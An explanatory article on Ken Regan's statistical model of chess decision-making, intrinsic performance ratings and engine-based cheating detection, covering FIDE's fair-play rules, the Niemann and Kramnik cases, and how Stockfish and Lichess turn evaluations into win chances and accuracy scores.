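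y = e^(−(δ/s)^c),

which is 1 for the best move and smaller for worse ones. If p₀ is the probability of the best move, the probability of any other move is

p = p₀^(1/y),

and p₀ takes whatever value makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a level position offers three moves, which the engine evaluates at 0.00, −0.20 and −1.00. The adjusted gaps are 0, 0.18 and 0.69. Regan and Haworth's values for players rated 2700 are s = 0.080 and c = 0.513. For the second move, (0.18/0.080)^0.513 is about 1.53, so 1/y is e^1.53, or 4.6. For the third move, 1/y is 20.6. Solving p₀ + p₀^4.6 + p₀^20.6 = 1 gives the probability of the best move, p₀ = 0.743. Players rated 1600 have s = 0.168 and c = 0.436, and the same steps give the values in the last column.

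| Evaluation of the move | Chance for a 2700 player | Chance for a 1600 player |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 74.3% | 64.6% |
| −0.20 | 25.5% | 29.2% |
| −1.00 | 0.2% | 6.1% |

The two players find the best move almost equally often. The weaker one loses a whole pawn nearly thirty times as often.

A more common model gives each inferior move a fixed fraction of the best move's probability. Regan reports in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (2025) that this doesn't work for chess. The two models differ most when there are several good moves. If the position above had two more moves worth 0.00, the fixed-fraction model would still give the 2700 player about a 10% chance of choosing the −0.20 move. In Regan and Haworth's model, the chance would fall from 25.5% to 0.6%.

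### Lopsided positions

Players make larger errors, as measured by an engine, when one side is already ahead. Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, measured this in tournaments with average player ratings of 2500 or more. Players 0.51 to 0.60 pawns ahead made almost twice the average error of players in nearly level positions, and players behind by the same amount made more than twice the error. Masters are unlikely to play half as well whenever they are half a pawn ahead. Regan and his co-authors concluded that people perceive differences in value in proportion to the existing advantage. Another reason could be that half a pawn matters less to the result once a player is winning.

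The adjustment shrinks each gap to allow for this. If v₀ is the evaluation of the best move and v that of another move, both in pawns and on the same side of zero, then

δ = | ln(1 + |v₀|) − ln(1 + |v|) |.

If one evaluation is positive and the other negative, the two logarithms are added. A slip from 0.00 to −0.20 counts as 0.18, while a slip from +2.00 to +1.80 counts as only 0.07. If all three moves in the example were evaluated two pawns higher, the 2700 player's chances of choosing them would become 65%, 34% and 1.4%. The expected loss would rise by about half, from 0.053 pawns to 0.081, so a plain average difference would show a decline in skill even though the player's skill had not changed.

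The adjustment also compresses large blunders. From a level position, losing two pawns counts as 1.10 and losing five pawns as 1.79, since either would usually lose the game. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, overstates the effect, writing that a centipawn has five times the impact at an evaluation of +0.20 as at +1.00. The ratio would be five if impact were inversely proportional to the evaluation, but the 1 inside the logarithm reduces it to 1.7.

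### Fitting the model to rated players

Regan and Haworth collected games in which both players' ratings were close to the same round number, such as 2400 or 2500. Their main set covered games from 2006 to 2009 and ratings from 1600 to 2700. They used only games from individual tournaments with standard thinking time, and left out the first eight moves, repeated positions and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. Most rating groups contained 5,000 to 25,000 positions.

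Rybka 3 analysed the games to a reported depth of 13, which took six to eight hours of processor time per game. Regan and Haworth estimated that it played at 2650 to 2700 at this depth, so it was no stronger than the best players whose games it analysed. For each group, a program then searched for the values of s and c that best matched how often the players had chosen the best move, the second-best and so on. The table gives some of the results, after smoothing, with the predicted figure before the actual one. Errors are in pawns after the adjustment.

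| Rating | s | c | Agreement with Rybka's first choice | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.2% / 56.3% | 0.056 / 0.056 |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 52.3% / 51.8% | 0.072 / 0.074 |
| 2100 | 0.130 | 0.471 | 48.2% / 47.7% | 0.099 / 0.102 |
| 1900 | 0.153 | 0.457 | 46.5% / 45.0% | 0.119 / 0.125 |
| 1800 | 0.149 | 0.450 | 46.4% / 45.4% | 0.117 / 0.122 |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 44.0% / 42.9% | 0.133 / 0.137 |

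The fit is close, but the model slightly overestimated the accuracy of nearly every group. Agreement with the engine rises by only 13 percentage points over 1,100 rating points. At the lower end, players rated 1800 did better than those rated 1900. Looking back in *Interview with Ken Regan* (Krunic, 2024), Regan called the data between 1600 and 2000 "recognizably wonky."

### Turning two parameters into one rating

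A player can have a better s and a worse c than another, so neither number works as a rating. Regan compares his solution to a magazine feature called Solitaire Chess, in which readers guess a master's moves, score points for each guess and look up their level in a table. In his version, a fixed set of positions from three world championship events in 2005–2007 serves as the test. For each rating group, the model predicts the average error that a player with those parameters would make on these positions. The prediction is 0.0572 for the 2700 group and 0.0883 for the 2200 group, and a straight line through the groups from 2200 to 2700 gives

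IPR = 3571 − 15,413 × average error.

To calculate a player's intrinsic performance rating (IPR) for an event, Regan fits s and c to the player's moves, predicts the average error on the fixed positions and uses the formula to convert that error into a rating. Each extra hundredth of a pawn of error per move lowers the rating by 154 points.

Regan and Biswas explain in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play* that fitting the model takes account of the choices the player actually faced, and that the formula compares everyone on the same positions. With the average difference, Guid and Bratko had to correct separately for the complexity of each champion's positions. The model also predicts how much a player's average error should vary by chance, which gives the rating a margin of error. Regan widens that margin by a factor of 1.4, because moves in the same game are not independent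 and the model is imperfect.

The approach resembles the theory behind standardised tests. In the Rasch model, the probability that a person answers a question correctly depends on the difference between the person's ability and the question's difficulty, following the same kind of curve as Elo's formula. Test designers can estimate difficulty by giving one question to many people, but chess positions rarely recur after the opening. Regan and Biswas therefore infer difficulty from the engine's values for the available moves, as if each position were a multiple-choice question with partial credit.

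A player who made no errors would have an IPR of 3571. Regan and his co-authors thought this plausible in 2011. If a 2800 player could draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent, Elo's formula would rate the opponent no higher than about 3600. Stockfish's rating against other engines is already higher than that. Other measures give higher ceilings. In *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023), Regan extended the lines relating players' ratings to how often they choose the engine's preferred moves. The line for choosing one of the engine's top three moves reached 100% near 4000, and the line for choosing its top move reached 100% at about 5400. The IPR formula is reliable only near the ratings used to fit it.

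### Have ratings inflated since the 1970s?

In 1981 Anatoly Karpov led the rating list with 2695. Thirty years later, 45 players had 2700 or more. Ratings have inflated if 2700 is supposed to mark a contender for the world title. Regan and his co-authors instead tested whether the same rating stands for the same quality of play. They fitted the model to games from two earlier periods and converted the results to IPRs with the formula for 2006–2009. If ratings had inflated in this sense, older players would have higher IPRs than recent players with the same rating.

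| Rating | IPR, 1976–79 | IPR, 1991–94 | IPR, 2006–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 2647 ± 45 | 2639 ± 43 | 2611 ± 58 |
| 2500 | 2559 ± 50 | 2482 ± 42 | 2510 ± 43 |
| 2400 | 2397 ± 47 | 2396 ± 43 | 2422 ± 42 |
| 2300 | 2277 ± 51 | 2237 ± 47 | 2293 ± 50 |

The average of the four groups fell by 11 points between the first period and the last, with a margin of error of about 34. With the smoothed parameters, it rose by 9 points. These figures don't show a trend in either direction, although Regan and Haworth wrote that "if anything there has been deflation". The figures make inflation of much more than 45 points over those thirty years unlikely.

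The average error in whole tournaments supports this conclusion. Regan and his co-authors analysed 57,610 games from 1970 onwards and grouped the tournaments by the players' average rating. Within each group the error stayed roughly constant over time, and in the strongest tournaments it has fallen since 1990. Opening preparation could be hiding some rating inflation, but the error also stayed level or fell when the analysis covered only moves 17 to 32.

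ChessBase's *The Elo ratings* measured average centipawn loss without Regan's model and found little change between 1993 and 2004 for players of similar rating. The loss fell after FIDE began to rate players as low as 1600, so the same rating came to indicate better play. Young players now enter the list with low ratings and take points from established players as they improve, which could explain the change.

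Regan and his co-authors also showed that the number of players rated 2203 or higher follows a standard curve for population growth with limited resources. This is weaker evidence, because a curve with three adjustable constants can fit almost any smooth growth that slows down.

### Intrinsic ratings of historical events

The formula uses only the moves, so it can rate games played before Elo's system existed. The table comes from Regan's compendium and gives the wider 95% ranges.

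| Title match | Winner's IPR | Loser's IPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1858 (unofficial) | Morphy 2124 (1698–2550) | Anderssen 2122 (1686–2557) |
| 1886 | Steinitz 2352 (2070–2634) | Zukertort 2320 (2079–2562) |
| 1921 | Capablanca 2808 (2633–2982) | Lasker 2525 (2300–2750) |
| 1927 | Alekhine 2812 (2699–2925) | Capablanca 2730 (2585–2876) |
| 1972 | Fischer 2650 (2434–2867) | Spassky 2643 (2459–2827) |
| 2000 | Kramnik 2969 (2814–3125) | Kasparov 2851 (2648–3055) |

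The ranges are too wide to say which player was more accurate in any of these matches, but they show that play improved greatly between the nineteenth century and the 1920s. Sonas's historical ratings, which measure success against contemporaries, put Morphy and Steinitz well above 2700, while Regan's figures for their games are below 2500.

In the 1927 match, Alekhine played more accurately than Capablanca by 82 points on Regan's measure, but a gap that size could be due to chance. Capablanca's IPR at that year's New York tournament was 2936, a figure Regan and his co-authors marked "not a typo" in an earlier draft of their paper.

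Choices in the analysis can affect intrinsic ratings as much as chance does. Regan and Biswas later recalculated the ratings for the 1972 match with a different treatment of repeated positions and a different fitting method. Fischer's rating rose from 2650 to 2751 and Spassky's fell from 2643 to 2613, although the games and the engine were the same.

Large collections of games give much steadier results. Regan and Biswas combined all the title matches from 1972 to 2012, more than 21,000 moves, and obtained an IPR of 2728, with a range of 2699 to 2756. This was close to the players' average Elo rating of 2730. None of these matches had been in the training data, and most of the players were stronger than any group used to fit the formula.

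An IPR from a single event can be misleading. At the 2011 Canadian Open, the IPRs of 31 leading players, each based on 200 to 400 moves, had a standard deviation of 218 points. The performance ratings calculated from their results had a standard deviation of 157, and their actual ratings had one of only 92. One player's IPR was 441 points below his performance rating and another's was 455 above. At this event, IPRs were a noisier measure of skill than performance ratings.

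### Difficulty and the depth of satisficing

The 2011 model used only Rybka's final evaluations, so it treated a subtle trap and an obvious blunder alike if they lost the same amount. Tamal Biswas, then Regan's graduate student, studied how evaluations change as the engine searches deeper. Biswas and Regan, in *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge*, define the swing of a move as

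swing = Σ (δ at depth d − δ at depth 19), summed over d from 1 to 19.

A best move with a large positive swing looks poor in a shallow search and strong only in a deep one. Players often miss such moves.

| Players | Found the best move, swing below 1 | Found the best move, swing of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 2200 | 62% | 21% |
| Rated 2700 | 72% | 29% |
| World Blitz Championship, average rating 2611 | 60% | 18% |

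An extra 500 rating points raised the success rate by eight to ten percentage points, while the difference in swing lowered it by more than 40. This fits the tablebase results of Anderson and colleagues.

Swing also helps explain a puzzle from 2011. When an engine gives several moves the same value, humans choose the first one listed more often than the second, about 58% of the time against 42%, although they can't see the list. Regan and Haworth corrected for this without knowing its cause. Biswas and Regan found that the first move listed had an average swing of 1.27 and the second 1.99. The first move usually looks good sooner to the engine and, presumably, to a human.

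The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" for stopping a search at an option that seems good enough. In *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), Regan illustrates the idea with a mistake that Kramnik made in his 2008 title match against Viswanathan Anand. Kramnik captured on d4 with his knight, and Stockfish 6 rated the capture as good at depths 9 to 14. At depth 15 it found a knight move that Anand would play five turns later, after which Black's passed pawn could not be stopped. Kramnik had missed it and resigned. His depth of satisficing was 14, the last depth at which the capture looked good.

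For a group of players, Biswas and Regan took the positions where the move played lost value as the search deepened. They averaged the engine's values for those moves and for the best moves at each depth, and found the depth where the two averages crossed. In a dataset of more than a million moves, this depth rose steadily with rating, from near zero for novices to just over 10 for the best players. Better players' mistakes therefore take a deeper search to expose, and a group's strength can be seen from its mistakes alone. An engine at depth 10 checks many lines that a human ignores, so the figure doesn't mean that grandmasters look ten plies ahead.

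Regan tried adding a third parameter to the rating model for a player's usual depth of thought, but the fit had many competing solutions and often settled on absurd ones. The current model instead uses a third parameter, h, that accounts for evaluations at lower depths, and Regan keeps it within narrow limits.

Even the current model does not remove the effect of difficulty. Regan tested it on players rated 2000 to 2200 at the 2024 World Senior Team Championship. Their IPR was 3235 ± 90, close to the best engines' ratings, on moves they played within ten seconds, but 1235 ± 170 on moves that took them 10 to 15 minutes. Anderson and colleagues had also found more mistakes after long thought. The model evidently can't identify the positions players find hard from the evaluations alone.

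A second test casts more doubt on comparisons between players. The same players had an overall IPR of 2175 ± 35, but their IPR was 2345 ± 125 in positions where the model predicted at least twice the normal loss, and 1635 ± 125 where it predicted at most half the normal loss. A model that corrected fully for difficulty would give about the same figure each time. In 2011 Regan and his co-authors suspected that their model favoured positional players over tactical ones. These results suggest that the current version favours players who get into dangerous positions.

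### What calibration on Elo rules out

The numbers 3571 and 15,413 come from players' ratings in 2006–2009, and the current version uses ratings from 2010–2019. If every rating in those years had been 100 points too high, every IPR would be too, and the two would still agree. The close match between IPRs and ratings in the title matches shows that the model is consistent at high levels of play, but not that a 2700 player should be rated 2700 rather than 2600.

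The model can find errors in official ratings that affect some groups of players more than others. At the Canadian Open, the 115 players who also had FIDE ratings averaged 2139 on FIDE's scale and 2211 on Canada's. Their average IPR was 2203, which supports the common belief that FIDE underrated Canadians because they played few FIDE-rated events. After the pandemic, Regan also used IPRs to check his corrections for young players who had improved while their official ratings stayed the same. At the Biel Masters in July 2023, the corrected ratings averaged 2408 and the IPRs 2383.

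Errors in the shape of the rating scale are harder to detect. In *A Strange Horizon* (2019), Regan reported that agreement with Stockfish 9 rose almost perfectly linearly between ratings of 1600 and 2700. When he extended the data down to 1000, the line bent. Either agreement with an engine is not proportional to skill at low levels, or the ratings there were distorted, and fitting a model to those ratings can't show which.

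Sonas showed from game results that stronger players had been scoring less than Elo's formula predicted. All the large shortfalls were in games where at least one player was rated below 2000. He proposed compressing ratings between 1000 and 2000 into the range from 1400 to 2000, which would correct nearly all of these shortfalls. One of Regan's engine measures implied a similar change, raising 1000 to about 1335. FIDE raised these ratings in March 2024, and Regan is retraining his model on games played since January 2025. Moves that used to give a beginner an IPR of 1000 should now give one of about 1400.

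## Engine agreement as evidence of cheating

Regan also uses his model to look for cheating. If it can predict how often a player rated 2400 will choose the engine's move, it can also identify a 2400 player who does so far more often. Any phone can now run an engine stronger than the world champion, and a player who secretly consults one will tend to play the moves that engines rate highest. Inferring cheating from such moves is much less safe, because strong players find many of them on their own.

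### Match rate, average error and the z-score

The match rate is the percentage of a player's moves that are the engine's first choice. In *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, Haworth, Biswas and Regan list several weaknesses of this statistic. A forced move counts as a match although it reveals nothing about the player. A player who chooses a move as good as the engine's gets no credit, even though some engines order equal moves at random. A second version of the statistic therefore counts any move with the same engine evaluation as the first choice. Regan's third statistic is the average error per move, adjusted for lopsided positions as in his rating model.

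None of these figures means much until somebody works out what an honest player would have scored in the same positions. Regan's model supplies the probability of a match in each position, and these probabilities add up to the expected number of matches. The z-score is then

z = (actual matches − expected matches) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how much the number of matches varies by chance.

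Suppose a player rated 2400 makes 250 counted moves in a tournament. Regan and Haworth's model predicts a match rate of 52.3% at that rating, or about 131 matches. If every move were independent and had the same chance of matching, the standard deviation would be √(250 × 0.523 × 0.477), or 7.9. A player who matches the engine 155 times, a rate of 62%, has a z-score of 3.07. An honest player would match the engine that often by luck about once in 930 tournaments.

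Moves in the same game are not independent, however. Regan widens the margins on his intrinsic ratings by a factor of 1.4, and the same adjustment would lower the z-score here to 2.2, which would occur by chance about once in 70 tournaments. The calculation also assumes that the player's rating is accurate. If the player were a teenager who had improved to 2700 strength before the official rating caught up, the expected number of matches would be about 140, and even the uncorrected z-score would be only 1.85.

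### Honest games that look engine-like

In *On the Limits of Engine Analysis for Cheating Detection in Chess* (2015), Barnes and Hernandez-Castro took a large collection of games in which cheating was very unlikely and looked for those that a simple test would flag. Haworth and colleagues reprint some of the most striking, including games played a century before anyone could consult an engine. The table shows how often one player chose Stockfish's move or one it rated equal.

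| Player and opponent | Year | Moves analysed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Morphy against Kennicott | 1857 | 10 | 100% |
| Paul Morphy against Schulten | 1857 | 13 | 100% |
| Paul Morphy against Maurian | 1866 | 12 | 100% |
| Max Weiss against Burille | 1889 | 26 | 100% |
| Walter Browne against Jan Timman | 1980 | 23 | 100% |

If Weiss had a 56% chance of matching the engine on each move, as a modern 2700-rated player does, he would match 26 times in a row about once in 3.5 million attempts. But some moves were easier to find than others. When an opponent captures a piece, for example, recapturing is often the only sensible reply, and nearly everyone plays it. If Weiss had a 95% chance of matching on each move, he would match all 26 about one time in four.

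Haworth and colleagues tested all these games with Regan's full model, which accounts for the alternatives available on every move. None reached a z-score of 2.75, then the minimum for statistics to support an accusation, and Browne's was below 0.50. The games were unusually forcing, so the model predicted high agreement with the engine.

Barnes and Hernandez-Castro concluded that the moves of a single game are not safe evidence of cheating. They also found that a game has no definitive rate of agreement with an engine, because the rate changes with the engine's search depth. It can change even between identical runs if the engine splits its search among several processor threads.

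### Testing thousands of players

Even a perfect model would flag some honest players, because a few will score unusually high by chance. The table gives the number of honest performances that would exceed various z-scores.

| z-score | Chance for one honest performance | Expected among 10,000 | Expected among 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 161 | 62 | 1,242 |
| 3.00 | 1 in 741 | 13 or 14 | 270 |
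| 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.003 | 0.06 |

The probability that a flagged player cheated therefore depends on how common cheating is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 players cheat and half of them have z-scores above 3.00. A test with that threshold flags 50 cheats and about 13 honest players, so 79% of those flagged are guilty. If only three of the 10,000 cheat, the same threshold flags one or two cheats and 13 or 14 honest players, so only about 10% of those flagged are guilty.

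People often confuse the chance that an honest player would score this high with the chance that a player who scored this high is honest. If the first is 1 in 741, the second need not be. The lecture slides *Predictive Modeling and Fraud Detection in Chess* call the formula that connects the two probabilities the most misapplied equation in science. They answer "Of course not" to the question of whether a suspect with a z-score of 3.10 is guilty.

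Choosing the data after seeing it overstates the evidence of cheating. An honest player who enters 100 online events in a year has a 13% chance of a z-score above 3.00 in at least one of them. An accuser who picks out that event and reports odds of 1 in 741 ignores the other 99. Trying several engines or search depths and reporting the most suspicious result has the same effect, as does starting the count at the first move that matched. Haworth and colleagues call the attraction of such coincidences "Canals on Mars syndrome", after the astronomers who saw canals in chance markings on the planet.

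Regan allows for this in his own work. His article for chess arbiters, *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025), describes two stages, a quick screening and a full test. Screening scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. A score over 60 may be a reason to take a complaint further. A score over 70 has a one-in-30,000 chance of occurring, but Regan reminds arbiters to consider how many performances FIDE screens. Among 200,000 honest ones, about six would score that high. He also notes that rumours often start when a player beats a series of opponents rated more than 300 points higher. In these cases, the screening reports often show that the opponents made more mistakes than usual, while the player's own score can be normal.

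It is better to treat the suspicious event as a reason to investigate and then test the player on other games, chosen in advance. Regan and colleagues also used their analysis of almost every major tournament as a scientific control for the anti-cheating work. Players before the 1990s had no engine strong enough to help them, so their games show how often honest masters reach high scores.

### What FIDE's rules allow

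Under its *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), in force since 18 November 2024, FIDE presumes that a player cheated if their z-score reaches 4.25 in online games or 5.00 in in-person (over-the-board) games, when there is no other evidence. When there is other evidence, a z-score of 2.50 or more can support it. The score must come from a method that FIDE has approved, and so far it has approved only Regan's, which combines his three statistics into one z-score.

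If FIDE's Fair Play Commission starts proceedings against a player whose score is over the limit, the player has to prove their innocence, so statistics alone can be enough for a finding of cheating. FIDE had relied heavily on statistics before it wrote these limits. In cases 8/2015 and 2/2016, the first in which its ethics commission considered such evidence, FIDE said the statistics were "of decisive significance" and that without them it might not have been certain enough to convict.

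FIDE considered how common online cheating is when it set the online limit at 4.25. It estimates that, at the observed rate of cheating, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that a player with that score cheated. Honest players reach 4.25 about once in 94,000 performances, so the estimate implies that roughly one performance in a hundred involves cheating, if every cheat scores above the limit. By the same reasoning, the in-person limit of 5.00 would imply a rate of about one in 3,500. FIDE does not state either rate in the regulations. It says that 1,000-to-1 odds meet the "comfortable satisfaction" standard used by the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which hears sporting appeals.

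The lower limit of 2.50 makes sense if the other evidence is independent of the moves. If an arbiter finds a phone hidden in a toilet cubicle and thinks the player is as likely to have used it as not, a z-score of 2.50 could raise the odds of cheating to as much as 160 to 1. But if the other evidence is a grandmaster's opinion that the moves looked inhuman, combining it with the z-score partly counts the same evidence twice.

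The limits also depend on the model being accurate for extremely rare events, which is hard to check. If Regan's standard deviation were too small by a fifth, a reported score of 5.00 would really be 4.00. Honest players would then reach a reported 5.00 about once in 32,000 performances instead of once in 3.5 million. His tests of the model in positions of different difficulty, described in the previous section, give some reason for caution.

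The rules also protect players from accusations. FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it is based only on the assumption that someone is playing too well for their rating, and it requires everyone involved in an investigation to keep it confidential. Alleging cheating without acceptable grounds for suspicion is an offence, though players may report a suspicion privately to an arbiter.

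FIDE's authority over online chess mainly covers its own events. Sites such as Chess.com police their own games using methods they do not fully publish. They also have data that arbiters lack, such as a player's activity on the site during a game.

### Hans Niemann

In September 2022 Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day. He later said he believed that Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than Niemann had publicly admitted. Niemann had admitted using an engine in online games at ages 12 and 16, but denied ever cheating in person.

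In a 72-page report that October, Chess.com concluded that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some for prize money. It called his rise in over-the-board chess statistically extraordinary, but said there was no direct evidence that he had cheated against Carlsen or in any other game played in person. Regan had tested Niemann's over-the-board games from the previous two years and found no sign of cheating.

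These findings are compatible, because Chess.com's accusation concerned online games and Regan's finding concerned games played in person. An extraordinary rise is weak evidence of cheating by itself, since one of the thousands of ambitious juniors has to improve fastest. Such a rise would, if anything, have raised Niemann's z-scores, because a fast-improving player's rating lags behind his skill. Regan's test, like any statistical test, could miss occasional help, but a negative result is not evidence of guilt.

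Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million. In June 2023 a federal judge dismissed his antitrust claims and declined to hear his state-law claims, including defamation, so no court decided whether the accusations were true. The parties settled that August. Chess.com readmitted Niemann but stood by its report, and Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence that Niemann had cheated at the Sinquefield Cup.

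In December 2023 FIDE's ethics commission fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason. It cleared him of making a reckless or manifestly unfounded accusation.

### Vladimir Kramnik's accusations

Kramnik, who ranked second in Guid and Bratko's comparison of world champions, began posting statistics about online players in 2023. Most concerned Titled Tuesday, a weekly Chess.com tournament of very fast games for titled players. FIDE's *Decision Case no. 12/2025* (2026) describes a May 2024 post in which he listed twelve leading players under a heading that called the event "Cheating Tuesdays". He repeatedly posted about Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster and popular teacher, who denied cheating. Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29.

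According to FIDE's Fair Play Commission, Kramnik relied on winning streaks, performance ratings and the accuracy scores that chess sites calculate. Streaks are especially easy to misread. A strong player who usually faces much weaker opponents might win 90% of the time. The chance of winning 40 particular games in a row is then 0.9^40, or about 1 in 68. Over 10,000 games, which a regular online player can easily reach, a streak of at least 40 wins should start about 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9^40, or 15 times, so finding one is very weak evidence of cheating.

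The commission asked Regan, Sonas and David Smerdon, a grandmaster and academic, to review the claims, along with earlier work on streaks by the statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal. All agreed that the streaks of Hikaru Nakamura, whom Kramnik had also singled out, were consistent with normal play. Smerdon applied Kramnik's own parameters to the 50 best blitz players on Chess.com and found that their streaks were normal too. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Nakamura's or Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games.

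Kramnik replied that the experts had misrepresented his method and that he looked for "overperforming streaks" rather than winning streaks. That distinction would answer an objection that he had ignored the strength of a player's opponents, but not the objection about selection, because anyone who searches thousands of games will also find runs in which an honest player does much better than expected.

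He also defended one post as a request to investigate an unusual record of 66-7-5 over five hours. That is a score of about 88%, which Elo's formula predicts for a player rated roughly 350 points above the opponents. Whether it was suspicious depends on how strong the opponents were and how many other five-hour sessions there were to choose from.

FIDE filed a complaint against Kramnik in November 2025, citing his statements about Naroditsky and the Czech grandmaster David Navara. Navara told FIDE that the accusations had caused him panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. Kramnik denied accusing Navara of cheating and denied that his posts had contributed to Naroditsky's death. The Fair Play Commission mentioned the death without suggesting that Kramnik had caused it.

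On 3 July 2026, the ethics commission unanimously found Kramnik guilty of bullying and of failing to be a role model. By a majority, it also found him guilty of other offences, including making reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations of cheating. It dismissed charges of dishonesty and of causing reputational harm. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine. The ethics commission imposed a two-year ban, with the second year suspended, and 12 months of unpaid work for the chess community.

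FIDE emphasised that the decision did not settle whether Kramnik's method works. He had not fully disclosed it and had refused to answer the investigators' questions, so the experts had only partial information with which to judge it. The majority held that this uncertainty did not excuse him, because an accuser needs adequate grounds, and a method that nobody else has validated does not provide them. The panel also observed that the people responsible for the other detection systems do not publish figures about named players.

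The panel's chairman, Khaled Arfa, disagreed with the majority about the accusations. He argued that publishing statistics is not itself an accusation, and compared it with Carlsen's withdrawal from the Sinquefield Cup. He took the ruling in that case (number 2/2023) to mean that there can be enough grounds for reasonable suspicion even if a full inquiry finds no cheating. He also thought Kramnik had acceptable grounds for suspicion, partly because other leading players had complained publicly about cheating in Titled Tuesday. The majority answered that general concern about online cheating cannot justify accusing particular people. The base rate supports the majority, because if 1% of players cheat, a named player about whom nothing else is known is still 99% likely to be honest.

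Kramnik rejected the ruling and said FIDE was punishing him for "raising legitimate concerns", World Chess reported. He has appealed to the CAS, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). He also announced in September that he was suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000 in damages.

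## Stockfish accuracy scores and their use in research

Kramnik relied partly on accuracy scores, the percentages that chess sites show players after a game. Lichess calculates its scores from Stockfish's evaluations. Economists have also used Stockfish to measure how age, polluted air and thinking time affect human decisions. Both the scores and the research results depend on what a Stockfish evaluation means, which the engine's developers have changed several times.

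### Stockfish's scale of winning chances

Stockfish evaluates positions with a neural network so small that an ordinary processor needs less than a microsecond per position. Engines with larger networks, such as Leela, need a graphics card. Stockfish's developers trained the network in the current version, Stockfish 19, on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network. The two engines' evaluations are therefore not fully independent, and some of their agreement may come from this training.

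Stockfish converts its network's output from internal units into centipawns for display. It used to do this by dividing by a fixed number, the value of a pawn in the old evaluation. After the switch to neural networks, the same centipawn score corresponded to different chances of winning in different versions. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), part of a site that tests each new version of the engine, lists the advantage Stockfish needed for a 50% chance of beating an equal copy of itself. It was 113 centipawns in June 2020, 134 in April 2022 and 167 in July 2022. In November 2022 the developers fixed this advantage at 100 centipawns.

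To keep it there, they refit the conversion to recent games from time to time. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) gives the latest fit, which uses about two million games. Its figures imply that Stockfish's chance of winning with an advantage of x pawns is

W = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − x) / 0.199)).

Replacing x with −x gives the chance of losing, and the remaining games are draws.

| Evaluation | Win | Draw | Loss |
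|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| +0.50 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 0.1% |
| +1.00 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| +1.50 | 92.5% | 7.5% | 0% |
| +2.00 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0% |

Even in games between two engines, the effect of losing a centipawn depends on the evaluation beforehand. A drop from 0.00 to −0.50 still leaves a 92% chance of a draw, while a drop from +1.25 to +0.75 cuts the chance of winning from 78% to 22%. These figures are for a position with 58 points of pieces and pawns remaining, out of 78 at the start, using the standard piece values that *Stockfish WDL Calculator & Visualizer* explains.

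The September 2026 update also reduced the conversion constant from 385 to 304, so an advantage that Stockfish had displayed as 78 centipawns became about 100. The previous update, in January, had only raised the constant from 377 to 385, according to Next Chess Move. Neither update affected the engine's play, but moves that showed an average loss of 30 centipawns before the September update would now show about 38.

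### From centipawns to a percentage

Lichess calculates accuracy in two steps. It first converts the evaluation into a winning chance, which it calls Win%:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1).

It then compares the player's Win% before and after the move:

Accuracy% = 103.1668 × e^(−0.04354 × (Win% before − Win% after)) − 3.1669.

A move that loses no Win% scores 100%, and one that loses 80 points scores zero. The table shows two moves that each lose 100 centipawns, one from a level position and one from a won position.

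| Evaluation before and after | Win% before and after | Points lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 to −1.00 | 50.0 to 40.9 | 9.1 | 66.2% |
| +6.00 to +5.00 | 90.1 to 86.3 | 3.8 | 84.3% |

The scores differ because the Win% curve is steepest at 0.00 and flattens as one side gets further ahead. In a level position, a mistake of only 41 centipawns would lower Win% as much as the second move did.

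The second move lost nothing by Stockfish's own model, since the engine wins practically every game from either +6.00 or +5.00. Lichess's curve is flatter because it describes people, who sometimes fail to win such positions. *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy* explains that any such curve is specific to a group of players and a time limit, and that Lichess's comes from rapid games between players rated 2300 on the site.

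Other players need a different curve. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* fits one to grandmaster games, using the arctangent function with a constant of 0.007851. Scaled to run from 0 to 100%, this curve gives a grandmaster an expected score of 71% at +1.00, compared with 59% on Lichess's curve and 75% for Stockfish against itself. On the grandmaster curve, the slip from 0.00 to −1.00 would lose 21 percentage points instead of 9, and Lichess's second formula would give it an accuracy of 38% instead of 66%.

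Lichess calculates a player's accuracy for a game as the midpoint of two averages of their move scores. The first is a weighted average. Lichess divides the game into overlapping stretches, measures how much Win% varied in each, and gives more weight to moves from the volatile stretches. The second is a harmonic mean, which very low scores reduce sharply. Suppose a player makes nine perfect moves and one blunder that scores 10%. If the blunder has three times the weight of any other move, the weighted average is 77.5%. The harmonic mean is 52.6%, so the final score is 65%, compared with 91% for a simple average. Lichess says it tuned the method to match players' expectations of what accuracy "should feel like".

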